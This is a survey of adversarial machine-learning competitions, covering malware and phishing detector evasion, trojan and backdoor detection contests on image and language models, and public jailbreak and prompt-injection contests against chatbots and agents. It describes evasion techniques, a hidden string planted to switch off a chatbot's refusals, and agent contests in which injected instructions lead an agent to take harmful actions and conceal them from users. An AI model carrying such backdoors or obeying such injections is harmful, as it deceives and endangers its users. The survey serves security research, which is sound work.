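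The defence track had a serious flaw. It scored detectors by counting evasions, which favoured those that flag more files, and it checked false alarms only once, at entry. Even a detector exactly at the 1% false-alarm limit would flag about 29 of the 2,870 files in a fresh Windows installation, too many for anyone to keep using it. After the 2020 contest, SECRET asked for false alarms to count at every stage, and in 2021 it suggested letting contestants submit harmless files to trigger them.

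The organizers also banned droppers, programs that carry another program inside them and save it to disk. SECRET, which had used one to win in 2020, objected that real attackers do whatever is easiest. The organizers replied that ordinary antivirus software would catch the original malware as soon as it reached the disk. The ban made the contest more realistic in one respect, although it excluded something real attackers do. SECRET still found a way to win under the new rule.

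### Why simple changes were enough

Most successful changes either diluted the evidence against a file or hid it. Dilution works because a detector learns what malware usually looks like, and much of what it learns is unrelated to the harm malware does. For example, a detector might add 1 point for each suspicious feature, subtract half a point for each reassuring one, and flag any file that scores above zero. A malicious file with six suspicious features and two reassuring ones scores 5. With eleven more reassuring features it scores −0.5 and gets through, although the program still does the same thing.

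In 2019, Ceschin and colleagues recommended detectors that ignore signs that a file is benign, which should avoid this problem. The non-negative network was an attempt at one, but in their tests enough added text affected all three detectors, including the non-negative one. Encoding the malicious part inside another program defeats this approach more thoroughly, because a static detector may then find no suspicious features. A defender could try to extract the hidden part, but SECRET doubted that anyone could do this within five seconds.

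Kaspersky's team first trained a neural network on EMBER, used gradients to find feature values that would make a malicious file look harmless, and built real files with those values. The files fooled several of the team's own models, but five of the six contest detectors caught them. The team then made simpler changes based on its knowledge of Windows files. These earned about 180 points, enough for second place before the sandbox check. But many of the altered files behaved differently in the contest's sandbox, and Kaspersky finished sixth.

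### Web pages and faces

Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) says that the phishing track was meant to attract people without much experience of malware. Contestants changed the code of ten phishing pages, such as fake logins, to get them past seven detectors. They could rewrite the code completely, but every pixel of the displayed page had to stay the same, which software checked by comparing screenshots. This limits visible change more strictly than any epsilon.

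Four contestants got every page past every detector. Most contestants in the track needed an average of five to eight queries per successful evasion. The winners, Vladislav Tushkanov and Dmitry Evdokimov of Kaspersky, said that real anti-phishing systems do not rely on a page's code alone.

The organizers dropped the malware tracks in 2022 but said the tracks might return. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) explains that the organizers made the phishing track harder by training some detectors on the page as a browser assembles it, which stopped the previous year's attacks. Biagio Montaruli won the phishing track.

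Adversa AI, a company that sells security testing for AI, supplied a new face recognition track. Contestants had to alter photographs of ten celebrities so that each person would be recognized as each of the others. Each of the 90 combinations was worth up to one point. The organizers measured how similar each altered photograph was to the original but did not use this in the ranking. They also stopped using the number of queries in the ranking, and this track alone received nearly 900,000 requests.

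According to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), Alexander Meinke won with 89.999912 points, and Zhe Zhao came second with 89.999494. Meinke pasted part of the target's face into the original photograph and refined the result with Square Attack, a gradient-free method that AutoAttack also uses. Several of the top entries combined two faces this way. A model that recognizes the target in such an image has not made much of a mistake, because part of the target's face is there. Jérôme Rony, presumably the JeromeR of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, came fourth without combining faces, and his images stayed closest to the originals.

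### How close was this to real antivirus protection?

The malware tracks rightly imposed two important rules by requiring altered programs to keep working and, from 2020, penalizing queries. Image contests had nothing like the first rule, and many academic attacks of the time were designed without regard to the number of queries.

The detectors targeted in the contests were only one layer of a real product. Endgame said in 2019 that none of its three detectors was fit for production, partly because they had no lists of known good and bad files. Commercial products also use signatures, which are patterns from known malware, and monitor the behaviour of running programs. Balazs found that signatures still caught most of the files that contestants had only padded with extra data. He recommended combining signatures, machine learning and behavioural detection, though he expected the combination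 to produce more false alarms.

Two tests with VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines, suggest that the other layers help but do not solve the problem. In 2020, SECRET's changes to ten of the contest's files reduced the share of engines that detected them from 79% to 62%. In 2021, SECRET measured a drop from 73% to 49% for its new files. None of these files was designed to fool those engines. Balazs warned that comparisons on VirusTotal have known limits, and the scans do not show whether a product would have stopped the program after it started.

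The contest also left out the vendor's reaction. Many products check a central service to see whether other customers have encountered a file, and a newly altered file would be suspicious because it would be unknown everywhere. A vendor can also update its detector, so a real attacker would have to keep evading new versions. In 2020 SECRET had beaten all three detectors three weeks before the deadline, and the models did not change in that time.

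It is hard to show that the contests improved any product. Antivirus companies took part, including Kaspersky and ESET. ESET's chief product officer, Jakub Debski, scored a provisional 133 points in 2019, according to the company's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world*. Kaspersky said the experience would help it make its own models less vulnerable, but did not describe any change. The clearest response was CUJO AI's overhaul of its phishing detectors between 2021 and 2022, but those detectors were made for the contest.

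### Newer datasets and a contest on Android

The contest's dependence on EMBER was a weakness because attackers could guess what defenders had trained on. *EMBER2024* (2025) is a much larger successor, with data on more than 3.2 million files in six formats and a challenge set of evasive malware that its creators believe is the first of its kind. Researchers can test a detector on the challenge set without organizing a contest, but the files are fixed, so they don't show how attackers would adapt to a new defence.

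The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network, brought the contest format to Android in 2025 at the IEEE's SaTML conference. *DeepTrust* (2025), an entrant's paper, describes three tracks, including one with attacks that change only the numbers a detector sees and another with attacks that change the app itself. Kaspersky's failed gradient attack shows why the organizers might want to test the two separately. In the track with altered apps, detectors competed on how much malware they still caught, and any detector with more than 1% false alarms was disqualified. MLSEC had used the same limit, and here too it is unclear whether the harmless test files were varied enough.

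The third track measured how detectors cope with changes in apps and malware over time, which MLSEC had left out. In *McNdroid* (2026), a newer Android dataset, detectors trained on apps from 2013 did much worse on apps from later years than on apps from the same period. Combining several views of an app, such as its code and its behaviour, helped in the later years but did not remove the decline.

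This decline comes partly from ordinary changes in software and partly from attackers. *REPLICANT* (2026) points out that malware authors keep adapting to avoid detection, so a test on later malware is partly a test against evasion. Such a test has the advantage of real attackers, but nobody knows which detector they were trying to evade.

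## Open contests on finding trojans, 2022 to 2024

The Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022 let entrants build trojans designed to evade detectors. An attacker can test a trojan against detectors and change it until it gets through, but TrojAI had told its teams not to invent attacks, so its detectors were rarely tested on such trojans. The challenge and the smaller contests that followed also had entrants work out what a trojan did and what triggered it.

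### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge offered $50,000 in prizes. In all, 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries, according to the organizers' report, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023).

The organizers trained 8,000 small image classifiers and made their trojans hard to find. They planted each trojan by fine-tuning a clean network, with penalties that kept the result similar to clean networks. They also trained the network to behave normally on incorrect triggers, so that a near miss would not help a detector find the right one.

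| Track | Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a network has a trojan | ROC-AUC | 0.74 | 0.9998 (Exness) |
| Target label | Name the class that the trojan produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% (HRI) |
| Trigger synthesis | Mark where the trigger patch lies | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% (HRI) |
| Evasive trojans | Build trojans that detectors miss | ROC-AUC of the best of three detectors (lower is better) | 0.74 | 0.49 (Di Tang) |
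| Final round | Detect one team's evasive trojans | ROC-AUC | 0.60 | 1.00 (Di Tang; IUB) |

Exness won the detection track with a simple model trained on weight statistics, similar to the detector built by the International Computer Science Institute's team in TrojAI. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that trojans may be difficult to plant without substantially changing the weights, which would help defenders. But the trojaned networks had also gone through a special round of fine-tuning, and a weight classifier may have partly detected the effects of that fine-tuning.

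Scores stayed low only in the trigger track. Entries there were scored by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. For example, two five-by-five-pixel squares that share 12 pixels cover 38 pixels in total and score 32%, slightly above the winner's average.

### Trojans built to evade detectors

Entrants in the evasive track trained 200 trojaned classifiers of handwritten digits. The organizers specified a trigger for each classifier, which had to work more than 97% of the time. A server ran three detectors on the classifiers and took the highest ROC-AUC as the score. One detector, MNTD, judges whether a network is trojaned from its outputs on a set of learned inputs. The server trained MNTD on each team's trojaned networks, so the detector had a good chance of learning that team's method.

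Detection ROC-AUC was 0.94 for trojans planted in the ordinary way, 0.74 for the organizers' own evasive trojans, and between 0.49 and 0.54 for the three best entries, about the same as chance. The scoring mistakenly rewarded teams for pushing a detector below 0.5. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.3 ranks trojaned networks below clean ones 70% of the time, so a defender could reverse its verdicts and get 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning trojans still beat the organizers' own after allowing for this, and that the MNTD detector did no better than chance. A detector's high score on trojans that nobody tried to hide is therefore poor evidence that it will find carefully hidden ones.

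For the final round, the organizers used the method of the second-placed team, NJUST, to put trojans in half of 1,000 new digit classifiers. They supplied no new training set because they wanted to test existing detectors, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Final Round Dataset*, a forum post for entrants. The best established detector reached only 0.60, but two entrants scored a perfect 1.00. One was Di Tang, who had also won the evasive track and so knew a good deal about making such trojans.

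Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may still find a trojan that evades existing ones. But the order of moves favoured that outcome, because NJUST had tuned its trojans to three known detectors and had no chance to respond to the new ones. The networks were also tiny, and in TrojAI, weight analysis worked less well as models grew.

### Recovering triggers from a language model

The 2023 edition used language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* lists a track on trojans and another on making a safety-trained model misbehave. In the trojan track, entrants worked on a model with 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters, in which the organizers had planted 1,000 trojans. Each of 100 target strings had ten triggers that made the model produce it. Entrants knew every target and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

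Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, a paper by participants, explain the two scores. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones:

$$\mathrm{Recall}(t) = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} \; \max_{s \in S_t} \; \mathrm{BLEU}(s, p)$$

Here *P*ₜ is the set of planted triggers for target *t*, and *S*ₜ is the set of submitted guesses. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1 based on the short sequences of words they share. If a target had only two planted triggers and the closest guesses matched them with BLEU scores of 0.5 and 0.1, recall would be 0.3. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), doesn't depend on the planted triggers. It uses BLEU to measure how closely the model's output for each guess matches the target. The contest ranked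 entries by the average of recall and REASR.

The winning team used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method that changes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, guided by gradients. The table compares the team's entry with the unmodified method, based on measurements by Maloyan and colleagues.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, unmodified | 0.109 | 0.068 |
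| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, winning entry | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winners could make the model produce almost any target, but they found hardly any of the planted triggers. Random sentences in the style of the training triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because some of their words match those in the planted triggers by chance.

Recall stayed low because a great many strings make a language model produce a given text. A search method can only measure how strongly a string produces the target, and the planted trigger often scored lower than some string close to it. Maloyan and colleagues could easily find a higher-scoring string by starting a search at a planted trigger in one of the development models. The organizers planted the trojans more tightly in the test models, but this helped only a little. Maloyan and colleagues also tried several other objectives, but none distinguished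 the planted triggers from other strings.

A high REASR is weak evidence of a trojan because, as they point out, models may have weaknesses of this kind that nobody planted. TrojAI's teams had met the same problem in image classifiers, where these unplanted weaknesses are called natural trojans.

One team found that the planted trojans had something in common. Searching for a string that produced one target was much faster when the search started from the trigger for another, even if the two targets had no apparent connection. The team used this shortcut but still did not find the planted triggers. Entrants also had help that a real defender would lack, including a complete list of harmful outputs and examples of triggers.

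The Competition for LLM and Agent Safety at NeurIPS 2024 again asked entrants to find trojans, this time in models that write code. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which reuses the task to test whether AI agents can do machine learning research, the triggers made the models write malicious code. As before, the contest gave entrants the targets and scored recall and REASR. It limited each guess to ten tokens, which ruled out long strings found by search. VIPL (2025), a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports that its team won but gives no scores.

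### Could people recognize the trigger?

A contest at the 2024 SaTML conference tested tools for explaining what a network has learned. It used a single network, an ImageNet classifier with 16 trojans (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*).

| Kind of trigger | Examples | Number | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto the image | Clownfish, green star | 4 | 92 to 98% |
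| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin, wood grain | 4 | 82 to 100% |
| Ordinary object in the image | Fork, donut | 4 | 31 to 43% |
| Ordinary object, kept secret | Spoon, carrot, chair, potted plant | 4 | 18 to 40% |

For each of the 12 public trojans, an entry had to include ten images or captions to help a person identify the trigger. The organizers showed these to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The contest built on *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), in which people chose correctly 49% of the time with the best method. That study also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in place of people, but people did better.

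A team led by Jieun Yun set the new record. It trained an image generator to produce patches that made the classifier give the trojan's wrong answer, and penalized patches that simply looked like that answer. The team also compared the trojaned network with a clean one to see which classes the trojan made the network confuse.

FEUD, the tool from TrojAI's evaluators at Carnegie Mellon, also begins by searching for a patch. It then has one model describe the patch in words and another redraw it more clearly. Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's images the most realistic in the contest, but the contest did not score realism. Style triggers remained hard for people to identify, even though one of them, elephant skin, was the most reliable trigger and worked every time.

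The contest also asked entrants to identify the four secret triggers by any means. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson of Oxford identified all four, and FEUD identified three. Nicolson's method lists the concepts that affect the trojaned network's answer more than a clean network's, and it needs no generated images. Four of the five entries found the chair trigger, although it worked only 17.6% of the time, so an unreliable trigger is not necessarily hard to find.

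All four secret triggers were ordinary objects, so this part of the contest did not test style triggers, on which most tools had failed. Entrants knew the 12 public triggers and could have adjusted their methods to them. Casper and colleagues conclude that people can now find patch and object triggers with the help of such tools. They are unsure whether the tools reconstruct styles badly or people cannot recognize styles from the results.

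### A hidden string that switches off refusals

Another contest at the same conference concerned chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. This training relies partly on people's ratings of the chatbot's answers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) explains that a dishonest rater can add a secret string to some requests and give high ratings to the harmful answers. The chatbot then behaves safely unless a request contains the string.

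The organizers planted a different string in each of five copies of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and asked entrants to find them. A separate model rated the safety of the answers, with lower ratings for more harmful ones. An entry's score was its average rating on hidden test questions, summed over the five models, and the lowest score won:

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| No string | 12.0 |
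| Third place (Cod) | −20.4 |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −29.7 |
| First place (TML) | −33.4 |
| Planted strings | −37.7 |

Twelve teams submitted valid entries. Mitka recovered one planted string exactly and another except for its last character. Only two submitted strings drew more harmful answers than the planted ones, both on the same model. TML, a team from EPFL, submitted the more effective one, which shared no tokens with the planted string. As in 2023, a search found an unintended trigger, but this contest gave full credit for it.

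The two leading teams relied on comparing the five models, which all came from the same base model, so unusual differences pointed to the planted strings. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models. They also planted the strings in a quarter of the training data, although 5% is enough for a successful attack. Strings planted in less of the data might be harder to find.

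### How the question differed from TrojAI's

Most tracks in these contests contained only trojaned models, and the entrants knew it. In TrojAI's detection rounds, about half of the models were clean, and a detector lost points for flagging them. A method that finds a suspicious string in every model can do well at recovering triggers, but it would be useless as a TrojAI detector because it would flag the clean models too.

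A defender may also detect a trojan without being able to describe it. In 2022 the best entries told trojaned networks from clean ones almost perfectly, but the best guesses at the trigger's location overlapped its true location by only 28%. In the chatbot contest, SRI-TrigInv, presumably from TrojAI's SRI team, finished sixth, although SRI's detector had a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024.

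A recovered trigger is more useful than a probability, because the owner can look for it in past inputs or block it. Both uses require the attacker's actual trigger, and the 2023 recall score measured how well entrants recovered it. The chatbot score measures whether any short string can switch off the refusals, which may be enough for an owner deciding whether to release a model.

### Contests in 2025 and 2026

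Rando and colleagues ended their report by doubting whether security contests are worth the organizers' effort or do much for research, but others kept running them. In the European Space Agency's Trojan Horse Hunt, open from May to August 2025, entrants had to recover triggers from 45 models that forecast spacecraft readings. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest drew 217 teams, compared with 18 in the 2022 detection track and up to 26 in the 2023 trojan track.

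Each trigger was a pattern of 75 time steps in up to three channels, and it made the model repeat the same pattern in its forecast. The winner, who competed as AmbrosM, exploited this repetition. If *f* is the model, *X* an ordinary input and δ a guess at the trigger, the guess changes the forecast by

$$G(\delta) = f(X + \delta) - f(X)$$

For the true trigger *T*, this change is approximately *T*. The winner therefore found a rough guess, replaced it with *G*(δ) and repeated the replacement, which brings the guess closer to *T* if it starts near enough. His average error was 4.4% of the trigger's range, compared with 17.3% for an entry of all zeros. Only half of the teams did better than that entry. The method would not work on most trojans, because an attacker does not need to make the output resemble the trigger.

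In the Anti-BAD Challenge, held with SaTML 2026, entrants had to repair trojaned language models by suppressing the trojans without training data or a clean copy, according to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*. The final score was the geometric mean of a model's usefulness and its resistance to the trojan, so a model with 80% usefulness and complete resistance would score 89.4. The winning team, AIST_ICT, scored 90.98 on the leaderboard of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), above the 87.45 of models trained without any trojan. Because a clean model has no trojan, an entry can beat it only by doing the tasks better or by making fewer of the mistakes that the test counts as successful attacks. The organizers' baseline, which averaged the weights of several trojaned models, scored 81.15. Like the leading methods in the 2024 chatbot contest, this method needs more than one version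 of the suspect model.

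## Public contests on attacking language models and agents since 2023

In most public contests on language models, entrants write messages until the model does something it shouldn't, rather than looking for planted weaknesses as in the trojan contests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the people it works for. The injection is indirect if the attacker hides it in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page.

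Entrants usually write these attacks by hand, whereas entrants in the image contests mostly submitted programs. The rules set no perturbation limit (epsilon), because there is no original input to stay close to. An attack succeeds if it makes the model behave in a specified way. A simple rule can check this if the goal is an exact phrase or a particular action, but otherwise another model or a person has to judge. The target is often a commercial model whose weights the attackers cannot see.

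### From DEF CON to LLMail-Inject

In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the Generative Red Team Challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON 31. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, eight organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, supplied models. Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, and winners received a graphics card. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* lists the White House and several technology companies as sponsors. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) described the challenge as the first public event of its kind.

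*Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages at the 2023 challenge at DEF CON 31, or about eight conversations per person. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) summarizes the fuller report that the organizers published that year. SeedAI flew in 220 students for the event. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organizers, argued in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* that public events bring in a wider range of views than professional red teams do. Contestants at the 2024 event had a harder task than finding single failures. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, they had to find flaws missing from the model card, which describes what a model is supposed to do.

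In HackAPrompt, a 2023 online contest, entrants had to make a model abandon its assigned task and output an exact target text, such as a key phrase, which made judging easy. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports more than 2,800 participants and 600,000 prompts, which the organizers collected for research.

A capture-the-flag contest at the 2024 SaTML conference let teams build and attack chatbot defences. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports 163 registered teams and 72 submitted defences. The organizers accepted only the 44 that passed a usefulness test, because a chatbot can resist attack by refusing everything. Malware detectors in MLSEC had a similar problem when they flagged nearly every file. In 137,063 chats, 35 teams broke at least one defence. The organizers released the chats, the defences and the contest software.

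Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest tested defences against prompt injection on two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level, and teams earned extra points for levels that few others solved. The contest had a $10,000 prize pool and drew 370,724 submissions from 621 participants in 224 teams, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues published the data in *LLMail-Inject* (2025).

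### Contests on agents

Agents are language models that can use tools, so a successful attack can make them take actions as well as produce text. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. For example, contestants had to make an agent working as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records, and make one selling drugs charge ten times the legal price for insulin. The organizers hid the models' names. Software judged each claimed success, and government experts decided appeals.

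The UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers paid for the $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) reports that contestants broke every model in every scenario. The success rate ranged from 1.47% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3. Seven models are anonymous at their developers' request.

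The organizers gave the sponsoring developers the full data and made 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. They planned to keep its leaderboard private so that nobody could tune a model to the attacks or misuse them.

The later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena took place near the end of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000, sponsored by the UK institute and several developers. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the answer. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

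Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depended heavily on the definition of success. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those counted as successes, because its answer also had to pass a test.

Gray Swan released the test software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which targeted an open model and did not work on the closed models. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Earlier contests had shared their data more openly. CAISI, the American institute, will use the data to improve its own security tests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

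According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the arena held further rounds in 2026, most recently in August. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest on agents that run with the same surrounding software real users have. Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026 (*Latest News*). DARPA's SABER program, by contrast, pays a professional red team to attack military vehicles.

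Some of the newest results come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The figures come from Anthropic's own tests, as quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
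| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

### A success rate is not a level of security

One success proves that an attack is possible. A success rate is harder to interpret, as the 2025 contest shows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning gave way 1,613 times in 110,089 attempts, and Llama 3.3 gave way 4,951 times in 76,228. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

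$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Attempts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*p* = 1.47%) | Llama 3.3 (*p* = 6.49%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 14% | 49% |
| 100 | 77% | 99.9% |

Llama is more than four times as easy to break in one attempt, but only about 1.3 times as easy in a hundred. The difference matters little to an attacker who can retry many times, but it does matter to one who has a single attempt.

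Attempts are not independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark on which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so the success rate for one attempt doesn't reliably predict the rate for many.

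The rate also depends on who is attacking and when. The ten best contestants in 2025, about 0.5% of the field, found 8,955 distinct successes, equal to about 14% of the total. The top five tied at 924, exactly 21 models times 44 scenarios, so they may have reached the maximum. OpenAI's o3 joined late, when contestants had had weeks to practise, which the organizers say may have raised the success rate of attacks on it.

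A contest's success rate can depend on whether it is calculated per chat or per submission. The 2025 contest had a success rate of about 3.5% per chat across all 22 models, but the organizers' paper also gives an average of 12.7% without explaining the difference. In the later arena, contestants could chat with a model several times before submitting an attack for judging, so the 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions.

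Comparing contests adds further differences:

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and UK institute, 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | about 900 | 3.5% |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 3.2% |
| Stormrae's King Arthur, 2026 | 14,959 | 64,526 | 4 | 0.008% |

The last row comes from the company Stormrae (2026), whose contestants tried to persuade a single agent to give up its prize money. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figures. The agent failed once in about 13,000 attempts, but this does not show that it is hundreds of times as secure as the others, because the average contestant tried only four times, at one task, against one system. The DEF CON results are just as hard to compare with those of people who worked for a month, because each DEF CON contestant had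 50 minutes.

Rankings within one contest are more informative, because the same crowd attacks all the models under the same rules. In the arena, most models were attacked by 130 to 160 people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people attacking it. They regard the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attack, since contestants could see the whole conversation and the organizers had asked for the vendors' extra filters to be turned off.

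That bound applies only to attacks no better than the contestants'. OpenAI later rebuilt the arena and used it to test GPT-5.1 against GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. The contestants had missed most of the weaknesses that a more persistent attacker could find.

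Many successes can also come from few distinct attacks. The arena's organizers removed exact duplicates but not reworded copies, and one contestant used nearly the same text for 63 successes across 21 scenarios. In a study described by Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools. At worst, attacks later succeeded in 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the copy trained on 7,132 attacks, and in 11 against the copy trained on 4,282. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated the same tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but training on the larger collection also gave worse results in two of the study's three other comparisons.

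### Have developers changed their models?

Developers mostly present the contests as a way to measure models. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5* that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan test. An earlier system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a new model, has a section on the benchmark from the 2025 contest. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, Anthropic has since replaced that benchmark because its models had nearly saturated it.

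OpenAI is more explicit about training, but it credits its own attacker, GPT-Red. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it uses GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 against attacks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training since GPT-5.3. OpenAI used the arena as a test to compare GPT-Red with people.

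Developers may have trained their models on contest data, since they received it for robustness research. If so, the models would probably score higher on benchmarks built from the same contests, and part of the improvement might not carry over to new attacks.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. But the two models scored almost the same on Anthropic's test of indirect injection, 20.0% and 20.8%. Both results can be correct, because the tests cover different attacks. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and proposed the arena, so a test by someone else would be more convincing. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

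## Whether contests steered research toward unrealistic threat models

Contestants attacking a language model may write any text they like. In the best-known image contests, attackers could shift each colour value by only a few levels, and critics blame those contests for years of work on the wrong problem. Their argument has four steps:

1. The leading contests scored attacks that make small, norm-bounded changes to images.
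2. Researchers work on whatever contests score.
3. Real attackers have no need to keep their changes small.
4. Contests therefore drew effort away from the attacks that matter.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made the related complaint that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games". The claim that contests steered research toward unrealistic threat models goes further than this criticism of papers.

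### What each contest let attackers do

The table compares the rules of the main contests and programs.

| Effort | What the attacker may change | What the attacker knows | Queries to the target | Do attacks adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Every colour value, by up to 4 to 16 levels | Nothing | None | No |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges, 2017 | Every value, by up to 76 or 8 levels | Training code, later the weights | None, later unlimited | Yes, once the weights were public |
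| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | Any colour value, but the smallest L2 change wins | Labels only | 1,000 per image | Yes |
| CAAD, 2018 (online) | Every colour value, by up to 32 levels | Nothing | None | No |
| Bird-or-bicycle contest, planned 2018 | Anything | Weights and code | Unlimited | Yes |
| RobustBench, since 2020 (main ranking) | Every colour value, by up to 8 levels | Weights | Set by the attack software | Only if outsiders submit such an attack |
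| CVPR 2021, white-box track | Every colour value, by up to 4 or 8 levels | Weights | 100 gradients per image | Partly, through each model's gradients |
| CVPR 2021, unrestricted track | Anything, but visible changes lower the score | Nothing | None | No |
| MLSEC malware, 2019 to 2021 | Any bytes, if the program still works | Weights in 2019, then mostly black-box access | Unlimited, but counted from 2020 | Yes |
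| MLSEC phishing, 2021 and 2022 | The page's code, but not its appearance | Black-box access | Counted in 2021 | Yes |
| GARD, 2019 to 2024 | Small changes, patches, sound, training data | Often the weights | Varied | Planned for most defences |
| TrojAI, from 2020 | Training data, to plant a trojan | Evaluators act as the attacker | Not applicable | Rarely |
| Trojan contests, since 2022 | Training data or weights | Organizers usually act as the attacker | Not applicable | Only in the 2022 evasive track |
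| Language-model and agent contests, since 2023 | Any text | Usually the model's replies | Often hundreds per person | Yes |
| SABER, from 2025 | Anything that works through the AI | No weights or passwords in advance | Not published | Yes |

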